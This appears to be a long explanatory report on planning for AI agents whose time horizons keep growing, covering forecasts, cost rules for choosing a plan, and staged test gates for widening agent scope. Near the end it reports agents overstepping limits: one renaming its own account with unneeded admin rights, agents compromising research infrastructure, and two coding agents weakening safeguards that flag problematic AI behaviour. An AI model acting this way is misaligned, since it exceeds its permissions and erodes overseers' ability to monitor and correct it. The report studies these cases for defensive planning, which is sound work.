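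The limit was heat. For decades, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could make chips faster without making them much hotter. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough, because tiny transistors leaked too much current. After that, any large increase in speed produced more heat than an ordinary computer could remove.

A random-walk forecast made in 2000 would have given little warning of this. The record was long and fairly smooth, so the formula would have produced a narrow range centred on continued growth. It assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, and the past speeds showed no sign of the limit. Engineers who studied power use had a better chance of predicting it.

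Transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds stalled, and total computing power rose with them. But extra cores speed up only work that a program can divide among them, so developers who had counted on faster clocks had to rewrite their software or accept slower gains.

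## What does a planner risk by counting on the trend, or by counting only on today's models?

Planning on the trend means committing now to work that needs abilities AI models don't yet have, while planning on the current state means committing only to work that models can do today. Planning on the current state still involves a forecast. Every plan takes time to carry out, so a company that builds only for today's models is predicting that models won't improve much before it finishes. The solar outlooks that held yearly installations level were the same kind of prediction.

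### Three cases for late 2027

The table projects the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 one year ahead under three assumptions: the current doubling time, the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, and no growth. The last column applies METR's formula to a month-long task (167 hours of human work), using a slope of 0.57, roughly that of GPT-5's curve.

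| Doubling time | Longest horizon after a year | Time until it reaches 167 hours | Success on a month-long task after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | 9.5 months | 60% |
| 7 months | about 89 hours | 18 months | 37% |
| No growth | 27 hours | never | 18% |

A forecast of no growth has the least support in the record, since the longest horizon has grown more than threefold a year on average since 2019. Growth could still stop, for instance if companies sharply cut their spending on compute. But a planner who assumes it will stop needs a reason, as does one who assumes steady 3.6-month doublings.

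The starting point is uncertain too. If horizons are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, these dates would move by about four months at the faster rate and more than eight months at the slower one.

### Two plans

Suppose a software company has 100 month-long projects due in late 2027, such as rebuilding separate parts of an accounting system. If it counts on the trend, it stops hiring now and expects to hand each whole project to an agent. If it counts only on today's models, it hires engineers and builds software that splits each project into pieces of about 27 hours, gives them to agents and checks the results.

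If horizons double every 3.6 months, planning on the trend works, but even with a 270-hour horizon, agents would still fail about 40 of the 100 projects at the first attempt, and the company would need people to find out which ones. Planning on today's models would also get the projects done, but the company would pay for engineers and software it didn't need, and a competitor that gave agents whole projects could charge less.

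If the doubling time returns to seven months, agents fail about 63 of the projects. The company that planned on the trend correctly expected agents to improve, but six months too early, so it has to hire in a hurry or deliver late. The company that planned on today's models does well. Agents now complete about 73% of its 27-hour pieces, up from 50%, and its only loss is that it divided the projects more finely than necessary.

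If growth stops, agents fail about 82 of the projects, and waiting longer doesn't help. The company that planned on the trend has gone a year without hiring and has to start again, while the company that planned on today's models loses nothing.

Dividing the projects late could rescue part of a failed plan. Cotra thinks month-long jobs may even benefit from a design document and a list of separate pieces. But she suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for a team to work on the pieces with no sense of the whole might take two months. A company that discovers in late 2027 that it must divide its projects will have to do so under a deadline.

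Even a 270-hour horizon might not be enough for month-long projects. METR points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It also isn't clear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone, which are very different abilities.

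### When one mistake costs more than the other

Planning for the most likely outcome is sensible only if overestimating and underestimating would do about the same harm. Otherwise, a planner should lean towards the less harmful mistake. The planner can calculate how far to lean with a standard rule from stock control, usually called the newsvendor problem after a seller who must decide in the morning how many newspapers to buy.

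Let c_u be the cost of each unit of capability that arrives without the company having planned for it, and c_o the cost of each unit that it planned for but that doesn't arrive. Let F(q) be the probability that capability turns out to be no higher than q. Raising the plan slightly above q saves c_u with probability 1 − F(q) and wastes c_o with probability F(q). It is worth raising the plan until these balance:

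c_u × (1 − F(q)) = c_o × F(q), so F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The planner should therefore plan for the quantile c_u/(c_u + c_o) of the forecast. If the two costs are equal, this is the median.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. If overestimating costs the company four times as much as underestimating, the rule gives a quantile of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the company should have planned for 15 hours. If the costs are reversed, it should have planned for 40. The November figure of 27 hours was well above the first plan and well below the second, but either could have been the correct choice given the company's costs. The rule minimizes the average cost over many decisions, though any single decision can still turn out badly.

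The same method works for the three cases for late 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner gives no growth a 10% chance and each of the other two cases 45%. Each doubling that the company prepares for but doesn't see wastes $300,000, and each doubling that it isn't ready for costs it $100,000 in lost savings. The quantile is 100,000/400,000, or 25%. The horizon has only a 10% chance of being 27 hours or less, but a 55% chance of being 89 hours or less, so the company should plan for 89 hours. The table shows the average cost of each choice, and what happens when the two costs are swapped.

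| Plan for | Overestimating costs three times as much | Underestimating costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | $227,000 | $681,000 |
| 89 hours | $124,000 | $236,000 |
| 270 hours | $319,000 | $106,000 |

(Counting in doublings or in hours makes no difference to the quantile, though it changes what c_u and c_o mean.)

With these probabilities, planning for today's 27 hours is the best choice only if overestimating does at least nine times as much harm as underestimating. For a planner who sees a 30% chance of no growth, the threshold is only about 2.3 times. Planning for today's models can therefore be right, but only if overestimating is much worse than underestimating or the planner sees a substantial chance that progress will stall.

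Some plans are all-or-nothing, so a small forecasting error can cost as much as a large one. If such a plan gains G when the capability arrives and loses L when it doesn't, it is worthwhile only if the probability of arrival is above L/(G + L). For example, a company might consider a plan that depends on agents handling month-long (167-hour) tasks within a year. If the plan gains $500,000 when it works and loses $1 million when it fails, the probability must be above two-thirds. Of the three cases, only steady 3.6-month doublings would take the horizon past 167 hours in time, and that case had an illustrative probability of 45%. The company should therefore turn the plan down, even though it thinks capability will probably grow a good deal.

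### Lead times and irreversible commitments

The choice between the trend and the current state matters much more when a plan takes a long time to carry out.

| Time until the plan takes effect | No growth | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 hours | 36 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 months | 27 hours | 89 hours | 270 hours |
| 24 months | 27 hours | 290 hours | 2,700 hours |

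A company that rents agents by the month and can change its methods in a few weeks hardly needs a forecast. Over three months, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than a factor of two, which is about the size of METR's usual measurement error. A university designing a three-year programming degree, or a government department signing a five-year software contract, has to plan for capabilities that could differ 100-fold. It is therefore worth paying for anything that shortens the commitment, such as the right to end a contract each year.

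Irreversible commitments need more caution than the average gain suggests, because the planner also gives up the chance to respond to new evidence. Suppose a company could dismiss a team of contractors now. If agents take over the team's month-long projects within a year, the company saves $1 million. If they don't, delays and rehiring cost it $1.5 million. If the chance of agents taking over in time is 45%, the company loses $375,000 on average.

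The company could instead spend $200,000 to keep the team for six months and then decide. If the evidence by then settled the question, waiting would be worth $250,000 on average, because the company would dismiss the team only when that paid off. But if the evidence was right only 80% of the time, waiting would lose about $5,000 on average, and the company would do as well by keeping the team.

Six months of public results may well be too few to show whether the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months or every seven. It would reach about 86 hours at the faster rate and 49 hours at the slower one, and measurement error could hide that difference. A test on the contractors' own past projects would be more informative, and the company could run it without waiting for METR.

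Dismissing people who know a codebase is especially hard to undo, because they can work on it many times faster than capable newcomers. If agents turn out less capable than expected, a company can hire new programmers within months, but it can't quickly replace the knowledge it lost.

### The best model and the usable one

The 27-hour horizon is for the best public model METR tested, on METR's tasks, at 50% success. Most planners' needs differ from these conditions, and each difference delays the date when their plan would work.

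If failures have serious consequences, the planner may need 80% success, which cuts the 27 hours to about five. At 99%, the horizon could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 minutes, depending on which curve the planner uses. METR can't settle this with its current task suite. If faulty tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Measuring the 99% horizon would also take many more tasks, including very short ones, which METR says are harder to design and to time people on. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have similar trends. That expectation is reasonable for METR's own tasks, but OpenAI's workplace data showed little sign of growth at 80%.

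The work may also be messier than the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, though the two models in the title have the highest ECI scores. Even a gap much smaller than the 33-fold one Naam estimated at OpenAI would wreck a plan with a fixed date.

The table shows the time a horizon would take to grow to 167 hours from each starting point. The figures for OpenAI's work are the October 2026 estimates calculated earlier from OpenAI's published success rates.

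| Starting point | Horizon now | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 5 hours | 18 months | 35 months |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 22 months | 44 months |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 33 months | 65 months |

A company that read METR's chart correctly and was right about the doubling time could still be two years early because it needed 80% success on ordinary work. The 16-minute figure is uncertain, but a slightly different success rate would raise it to 28 minutes, shortening the wait by only three months. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 80% horizon at work is growing at anything like these rates.

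Getting access to a new model causes a shorter delay. METR (2026) summarises tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and dates its observations to 23 September. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by 35% in that time. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards that may block some work a security company needs.

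METR's chart can also lag behind the models available, so its highest point may not be the best model on sale. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. Its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a published horizon.

Frontier agents can also be expensive. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. At $50 an hour, $2,400 would pay a programmer for six eight-hour days. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so eight hours of agent time cost roughly as much as eight hours of a programmer's, though running time isn't the same as useful work. OpenAI evidently finds the expense worthwhile. In its survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give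 up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A company with easier work and a smaller budget might prefer a cheaper model with a shorter horizon.

### Start now or wait for better models?

Planners who expect models to improve quickly may want to postpone a large project and do it with a better model. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this kind of delay makes sense for a computer calculation that would run for years. Under Moore's law, the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months, so a scientist who bought a computer later would get a faster one for the same money.

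Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on today's computer, D the doubling time of speed and s the number of months the scientist waits before buying. The total time until the result is:

T = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Each month of waiting adds one month at the start. The first month also shortens the calculation by about N × ln 2 / D months, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore pays only if N × ln 2 / D is greater than one:

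N > D / ln 2

For Moore's law, D is 18 and the threshold is about 26 months. The scientist should start any shorter calculation immediately. For a longer one, setting the derivative of T to zero gives the best wait:

s = (D / ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / D)

After that wait, the calculation always takes D/ln 2 months, however large it is. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer should start after a year. It then runs for 26 months and finishes 3.25 months earlier than if the scientist had started straight away.

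*Simulations* (2012), a physics text on the pitfalls of computer simulation, makes the same argument about problems that are "tantalisingly close" to solvable. It also warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If it fails during the wait, the scientist will have wasted that time.

AI's 3.6-month doubling time doesn't belong in the formula, because it describes time horizon rather than speed. An agent whose horizon has doubled can complete longer tasks, but it won't necessarily finish the old ones in half the time. Using the figure anyway would give a threshold of 5.2 months and wrongly imply postponing any project that takes longer than that. A longer horizon may save little on a project of many day-long tasks that agents already do well. If the project is one indivisible task far beyond the horizon, today's agent may never succeed, so N has no meaningful value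 and the alternatives are to wait or to use people.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured speed more directly. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them up to eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Suppose a project would take N months with today's model, and a model that speeds up the work by the same ratio is w months away. Waiting for it finishes the project sooner only if w + N/1.8 is less than N, which means N must be more than 2.25 × w. A six-month wait therefore saves time only if the project would otherwise take more than 13.5 months. This is one pilot on one easily scored task, so the ratio could be very different for other work.

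Gottbrath and colleagues also assumed that the scientist buys one computer and keeps it until the calculation ends. A company that rents agents can usually switch to a better model halfway through and keep the finished work. If switching is free and speed improves smoothly, the total time becomes:

T = (D / ln 2) × ln(1 + N × ln 2 / D)

This is always shorter than waiting. The table applies each approach to a project that would take 12 months with today's model. It uses a wait of 4.35 months, which is the best length if speed doubles every 3.6 months.

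| Approach | Speed doubles every 3.6 months | Speed doubles every 7 months | Speed stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and never switch | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Wait 4.35 months, then start | 9.5 months | 12.2 months | 16.4 months |
| Start now and keep switching | 6.2 months | 7.9 months | 12 months |

Waiting beats starting now only if the company can't switch models later, and most of the benefit of waiting disappears if progress is slower than expected. A new model may need different instructions and new checks, so the true times for switching would be somewhat longer than these.

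The stronger argument for waiting is cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a company may save a lot of money by postponing work that nobody needs yet. It makes sense to postpone a large, routine job with no deadline, such as translating an archive of old documents.

### What early work teaches

A company that waits will get a better model, but it won't learn how well agents do its own work. If it uses agents now, it can find out which of its jobs they fail at, how long those jobs take its own staff and how much time people spend checking the results, none of which METR can tell it. It can also keep a set of past jobs and test each new model on them, which it needs to do anyway if it wants to give agents more work as they improve.

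It can also learn to describe work precisely, which may help as much as a better model. In March 2026, when Opus 4.6's measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. Her examples included writing a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). Going from 12 to 100 hours takes about three doublings, or 11 months of progress at the current rate. The evidence is a few impressive but imperfect projects, and a compiler is an unusually good case because the language's rules are already written down. Most companies would have to write such rules themselves, which takes practice.

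Reviewing agents' work also takes practice. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, but withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company that waits for much better agents and then adopts them all at once will receive a large amount of work before it has learned how to check it.

Some early work may be useless within a year, such as software that splits jobs into small pieces because today's agents can't handle large ones. Clear specifications, automatic checks and records of past failures should remain useful with any later model, and they are worth having even if models stop improving.

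## How can a roadmap widen its scope as capability grows?

A team can plan without relying on a single forecast if it commits only to work that agents can already do and decides in advance what evidence would justify giving them more. An agent's scope is the length and kind of task the team lets it take on, the permissions it holds, and how much of its work people check. A gate is a test result, fixed in advance, that an agent must reach before the team gives it a wider scope.

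A hypothetical team of eight programmers maintains the booking software for a chain of clinics. They currently give agents fixes that would take a programmer up to an hour, and they would like to hand over week-long projects as soon as agents can do them. Agents' horizons on this team's work would grow from one hour to 40 in about 19 months if they doubled every 3.6 months, or in just over three years if they doubled every seven months. The team can't tell which rate to expect, so its roadmap has stages but no promised dates.

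### Sorting the work

The team lists the jobs it finished over the past year and records how long each took, how someone could check the result, and how serious a mistake would be.

| Job | Programmer's time | How the team checks it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the date format on receipts | 30 minutes | Automatic tests | Minutes to undo |
| Speed up the search page | 4 hours | Automatic tests and a timer | Minutes to undo |
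| Change how the system charges cancellation fees | 4 hours | Automatic tests, then a person | Wrong charges to patients |
| Design a new screen for receptionists | 8 hours | Receptionists try it | Some wasted work |
| Move patient records to a new database | 40 hours | A program compares old and new records | Lost or exposed records |

Sorting tasks by length alone would group the search page with the cancellation fees. An agent may be equally good at both, but the team can tolerate an hour of slow searches more easily than overcharging patients, so people should keep handling the fees for longer.

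The times in the second column aren't comparable with METR's, because Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to each project. This isn't a problem as long as the team always uses its own times and doesn't take its horizon from METR's chart.

Agents can also be much better at one kind of job than another, as OpenAI found with monitoring training runs and writing inference code. A team that finds a gap like this should set a separate gate for each kind of work.

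### Making a test from finished jobs

Finished jobs make good tests because the team already knows what a correct result looks like. For each job, the team saves the code as it stood beforehand, the request the programmer received, and the checks the finished work had to pass. It can then give the same jobs to every new model.

The agent must not be able to look up the answer, so the team deletes later versions of the code from the test copy and uses private work, since a model may have trained on anything published. The team also sets aside some jobs that it never uses while improving the agent's instructions. Otherwise, a better score may only show that the instructions now suit the jobs used to improve them.

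Reviews that open-source maintainers did for METR showed that passing the automatic tests is too low a standard for some of this work. A programmer should therefore judge at least a sample of the results as if they were about to go to the clinics.

The test also needs many different jobs, because repeated attempts at the same one usually give the same result.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose that the team wants agents to succeed on at least 80% of jobs lasting one to four hours. A score of 40 out of 50 looks sufficient, but an agent with a true success rate of 70% would score that well about 8% of the time. The team can allow for luck with a Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. Its lower end is:

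lower end = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of trials that succeeded, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The lower end is 78.6% with 45 successes in 50 trials and 81.2% with 46, so the agent needs 46 successes to pass.

The table shows how the number of trials affects an 80% gate. The last three columns give the chance of passing for agents with different true success rates.

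| Trials | Successes needed | True rate 80% | True rate 90% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 46 | 2% | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 88 | 3% | 80% | nearly 100% |

An agent can't pass the gate with fewer than 16 trials, even with a perfect score. With 50 trials, an agent that only just meets the standard rarely passes, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% also fails more than half the time. Adding trials raises the 90% agent's chance of passing much more than the marginal agent's.

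Teams have to rely on permissions to guard against rare disasters, because they can't run enough trials to rule them out. If an agent gets through 50 jobs without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 jobs in a row without one. Even 1% would be far too high for moving patient records, and a team could never run enough trials to rule out one disaster in 10,000. It could, for instance, let the agent work only on a copy of the records until a person has compared it with the original.

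The 80% standard is also adjustable. It should depend on how much harm failures do, by the same reasoning as the loss rule for choosing how far ahead to plan. If the team can recognise and discard a failed attempt in a minute, it might accept 50%.

### Widening and narrowing

The team now writes down its stages. Each changes only one thing.

| Stage | Longest task | What the agent may do | What people review |
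|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | Edit a copy of the code | Every change |
| 2 | 4 hours | Edit a copy of the code | Every change |
| 3 | 4 hours | Edit a copy of the code | All risky changes and a third of the rest |
| 4 | 8 hours | Edit a copy of the code | All risky changes and a third of the rest |
| 5 | 8 hours | Also release changes that are quick to undo | All risky changes and a third of the rest |
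| 6 | 40 hours | Also release changes that are quick to undo | All risky changes and a third of the rest |

If the team allowed longer tasks and reduced review in the same week, and faults then rose, it wouldn't know which change to reverse. Reviewers would also see less of the agent's work just as that work became harder.

Each stage needs different evidence. Before assigning longer tasks, the team tests the agent on past jobs of the new length. Before reviewing fewer changes, it might require that reviewers have found no serious fault in the last 300 low-risk changes. When a new model comes out, the team repeats the tests for the current stage before switching, because a model that is better on average can be worse at particular jobs.

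The team also decides beforehand when to go back a stage. Narrowing the agent's scope should need less evidence than widening it, since the team loses little by being cautious for a few weeks. One possible rule is to go back if 11 or more of the latest 50 changes fail. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would trigger that rule in only about 1% of batches of 50, while one that had fallen to 70% would trigger it in 92%. A single serious event, such as an attempt to open records that the agent has no permission to see, should also be enough. The rule should name the person who makes the decision, so that nobody has to argue for going back during a problem.

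OpenAI narrowed what its agents could do in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class work fell by a further 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by switching to other models.

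The August restriction was much less disruptive because there was somewhere else to move the work. The clinic team has the same advantage if it keeps the previous stage in working order and returns to it instead of turning its agents off.

### Assumptions behind the roadmap

Even a roadmap without dates depends on assumptions. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* explains how to find them, using a method he and colleagues developed for the US Army. Planners start with a finished plan and look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable to events. For each one, they choose a signpost (a warning sign that the assumption is failing), a shaping action (something that makes the assumption more likely to hold) and a hedging action (preparation in case it fails).

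Dewar illustrates this with a dinner on a restaurant patio. Phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and joining a motoring club in case the car breaks down is a hedging action. The diner can't control the weather, so they check the forecast.

| Assumption in the clinic team's roadmap | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will keep improving at this team's work | Test scores don't rise for six months | Write clearer requests | Keep enough programmers to do the work |
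| Agents will stay affordable | Cost per accepted change rises for two months | Agree prices in advance | Keep the tests usable with another company's models |
| Programmers can review what agents produce | Changes wait more than two days for review | Ask agents for smaller changes | Limit how many changes can be waiting |

The team has almost no influence over model progress, so for the first assumption it relies mostly on its signpost and hedge. The third assumption is the easiest to miss because the roadmap itself creates the problem. Dewar warns that planning can introduce new assumptions in this way.

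According to RAND's summary of Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar's evidence that the method prevents such surprises consists mainly of cases. In late 2000, for example, he and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so the warning left it less surprised but not much better prepared. Signposts are of little use unless planners have decided how to respond to them.

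### Checkpoints for week-long projects

The last stage is hard to test. Fifty week-long projects would take a programmer about 2,000 hours, or a full year of work. Even if the agent finished them quickly, a programmer who took a day to judge each result would need ten weeks to evaluate a single model. The team might manage ten projects. If nine succeeded, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be about 60%, which is useful but well short of 80%.

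Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan developed a method for new businesses, called discovery-driven planning, to handle decisions that planners can't fully test in advance. Their paper *Discovery-Driven Planning* begins with large companies that lost heavily on unfamiliar ventures. Federal Express spent $600 million on a fax service called Zapmail before dropping it, and Disney's European theme park lost more than $1 billion in about two years. McGrath and MacMillan argue that companies could have prevented many such failures.

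Planners begin with the result they want and work backwards to what would have to be true. In McGrath's example, a writer wants to earn $100,000 a year from a newsletter. At $10 a month, that takes about 992 subscribers after fees. If one visitor in five subscribes, the writer needs about 5,000 visitors. The writer doesn't know yet whether these assumptions hold, so the plan sets checkpoints that test them cheaply, beginning with whether anyone will read the newsletter for free. McGrath recommends releasing money only as a venture passes each milestone, as venture capital firms do.

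The clinic team can do the same calculation. Suppose a week-long project would take a programmer 40 hours, and is worth handing to an agent only if that saves an average of at least 20 hours. Suppose also that describing the project and reviewing the result take 12 hours, and that a programmer must do the whole project if the agent fails. The expected saving is then 40 × s − 12 hours, where s is the agent's success rate, so the agent must succeed at least 80% of the time. If the team could cut description and review to six hours, 65% would be enough. The team may therefore gain more from practising its descriptions than from waiting for a slightly better model.

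Each project can have its own checkpoints. The agent might first produce a design, then a rough version that handles one clinic, then the full version, with a programmer deciding at each point whether to continue. An early mistake would waste a day instead of a week. But if a project goes well only because a programmer corrected the design, the team shouldn't count it as evidence that the agent can do week-long work alone.

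### What lasts and what expires

Some of what the team builds for today's agents will soon be obsolete. A third method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, allows for this. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for problems such as flood protection, where nobody knows how far the sea will rise. Planners estimate when each measure will stop meeting its objectives (its "sell-by date") and map the measures that could follow, in a diagram like a metro map. They then take the first steps and monitor conditions to see when to switch to another measure.

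In their example, the lower Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, existing water policy would probably be adequate for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add another ten. Some early choices would rule out later ones. If the government built large pumps to keep a lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra fresh water by letting the lake rise. A software team would face a similar problem if it wrote all its instructions in a form that only one company's agents can use.

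Planners need only a rough estimate of when a tool will become unnecessary. Suppose the clinic team wants software that splits day-long jobs into one-hour pieces. The splitter will be unnecessary once agents can handle eight-hour jobs, which is three doublings away, or between 11 and 21 months at the two growth rates. If it takes 120 hours to build and saves ten hours a week, the team recovers that time in 12 weeks, so it is worth building. If it takes 600 hours, recovering the time takes about 14 months, so it is worth building only if agents improve slowly.

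Water planners mostly watch for the point at which a measure stops being good enough. An AI plan can also become out of date because models improve. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, add "opportunity tipping points", and a model suddenly passing the gate for eight-hour jobs would be one. The team's plan should include a response to this, or the team may keep using the splitter out of habit.

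Nobody has shown that any of these methods produces better results than ordinary planning. Haasnoot and colleagues tested theirs on a much simplified case, and they quote Dewar and others, who wrote in an earlier paper that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Still, the methods complement each other well. Dewar's helps the team see what it is relying on, McGrath and MacMillan's limits what it spends before it has evidence, and Haasnoot's helps it avoid choices that it can't reverse.

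Tests, records, permissions and clear task descriptions will probably stay useful as agents become more capable. Wang and colleagues, who studied 95 failed agent runs, describe a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take and its budget. For the search page, the task might be to return results in under a second while leaving every booking unchanged. The agent could edit the search code but not the database, and spend up to $50.

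They judged that three controls would together have addressed most of the failures: fixing such a description at the start, having an independent judge read the evidence that agents ignored, and re-checking beliefs against the real system. Nobody tried these controls on the failed runs, so this is an informed guess. In at least one run, the agent clearly had more permissions than it needed. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" while logged in as an administrator, though its task gave it no reason to edit user accounts. It couldn't have renamed the account without administrator rights.

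Good records help a team find the cause of a failure. In one collection of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A team that saved only final answers would have blamed the model. Records of payments and messages also matter because an agent that restarts from a saved point may send them again.

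People who build AI products often recommend planning for better models. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has advised developers to build for the model they expect in six months. In a 2024 podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged start-ups to assume that models would keep improving, and warned that OpenAI would overrun those whose products only fixed a weakness in current models. Both work for companies that profit when customers design products around the next model, but they also see unreleased models before outsiders do, so their advice may be well informed.

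In six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 at the recent rate and 1.8 at the older one. That growth is a good reason to avoid expensive workarounds and to write tests now for jobs that agents still fail, but it doesn't justify promising a customer a feature that depends on the next model.

### How users widen scope in practice

Most people seem to give agents more freedom because they get used to them, without a formal gate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

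Experienced users also stepped in more often, interrupting 9% of Claude's turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong.

Part of the change may come from which users stayed. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a very heavy user and may have trusted agents more from the start. The default settings also require approval of every action, so some people may have taken a while to change them.

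The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. They grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

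Anthropic sells these agents, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded. Turn length is also a poor measure of scope, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. Even so, model improvements alone can't easily explain the smooth growth in turn length. If agents can already handle more than users give them, a team with good tests might be able to widen scope without waiting for a new model.

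The study also found that on Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. This isn't necessarily careless, because approving every step of a long job quickly becomes impractical. But a team that widens scope by habit could end up watching only the easy work, which is roughly the reverse of the clinic team's plan.

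### Do gates take too long?

Running a gate doesn't have to take long. If the team spends two weeks testing each new model and horizons double every 110 days, horizons grow by about 9% during the testing.

The strict pass mark causes a much longer delay. Suppose an agent's true success rate has just reached 80%. Going by the slope of METR's curve for GPT-5, raising that rate to 90% would take about five months of progress at the recent pace. The agent would then have only a 43% chance of passing the 50-trial gate. Running 100 trials instead would raise that chance to 80%. A team that finds its gates too slow should therefore collect more test jobs before it lowers the standard. It could also accept weaker evidence for work that is quick to check and undo, where a mediocre agent would do little harm.

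No gate will suit every planner. A start-up that will run out of money in six months may sensibly skip some of the tests, as long as a mistake would hurt only the start-up.

### Gaming the gate

People who want an agent to pass can usually manage it by choosing easy jobs, counting assisted successes or retesting until it passes by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has about a 2% chance of passing the 50-trial gate, but if the team tests ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 17%. The team should decide in advance how many attempts count, and ask someone who gains nothing from the result to choose the jobs. Using new jobs for each major decision would also help.

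Agents may interfere with the checks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report from October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The clinic team should give agents no more than read access to its tests and records.

OpenAI's research goals, for example, are stages that are hard to use as gates. The company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman set both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few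 days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it and judged its own results. OpenAI's definition also gives no success rate and no limit on how much help a person may provide. The missing limit on help matters because people had stepped in on over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's data. OpenAI may well have built what it described, but a customer couldn't tell from the announcement whether to give the system a two-day job.

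Staged goals like these still help a company prepare its staff and computers, and they give the public a rough idea of where the company is heading. To work as gates, they would need a pass mark and an outside tester.

### Review as the bottleneck

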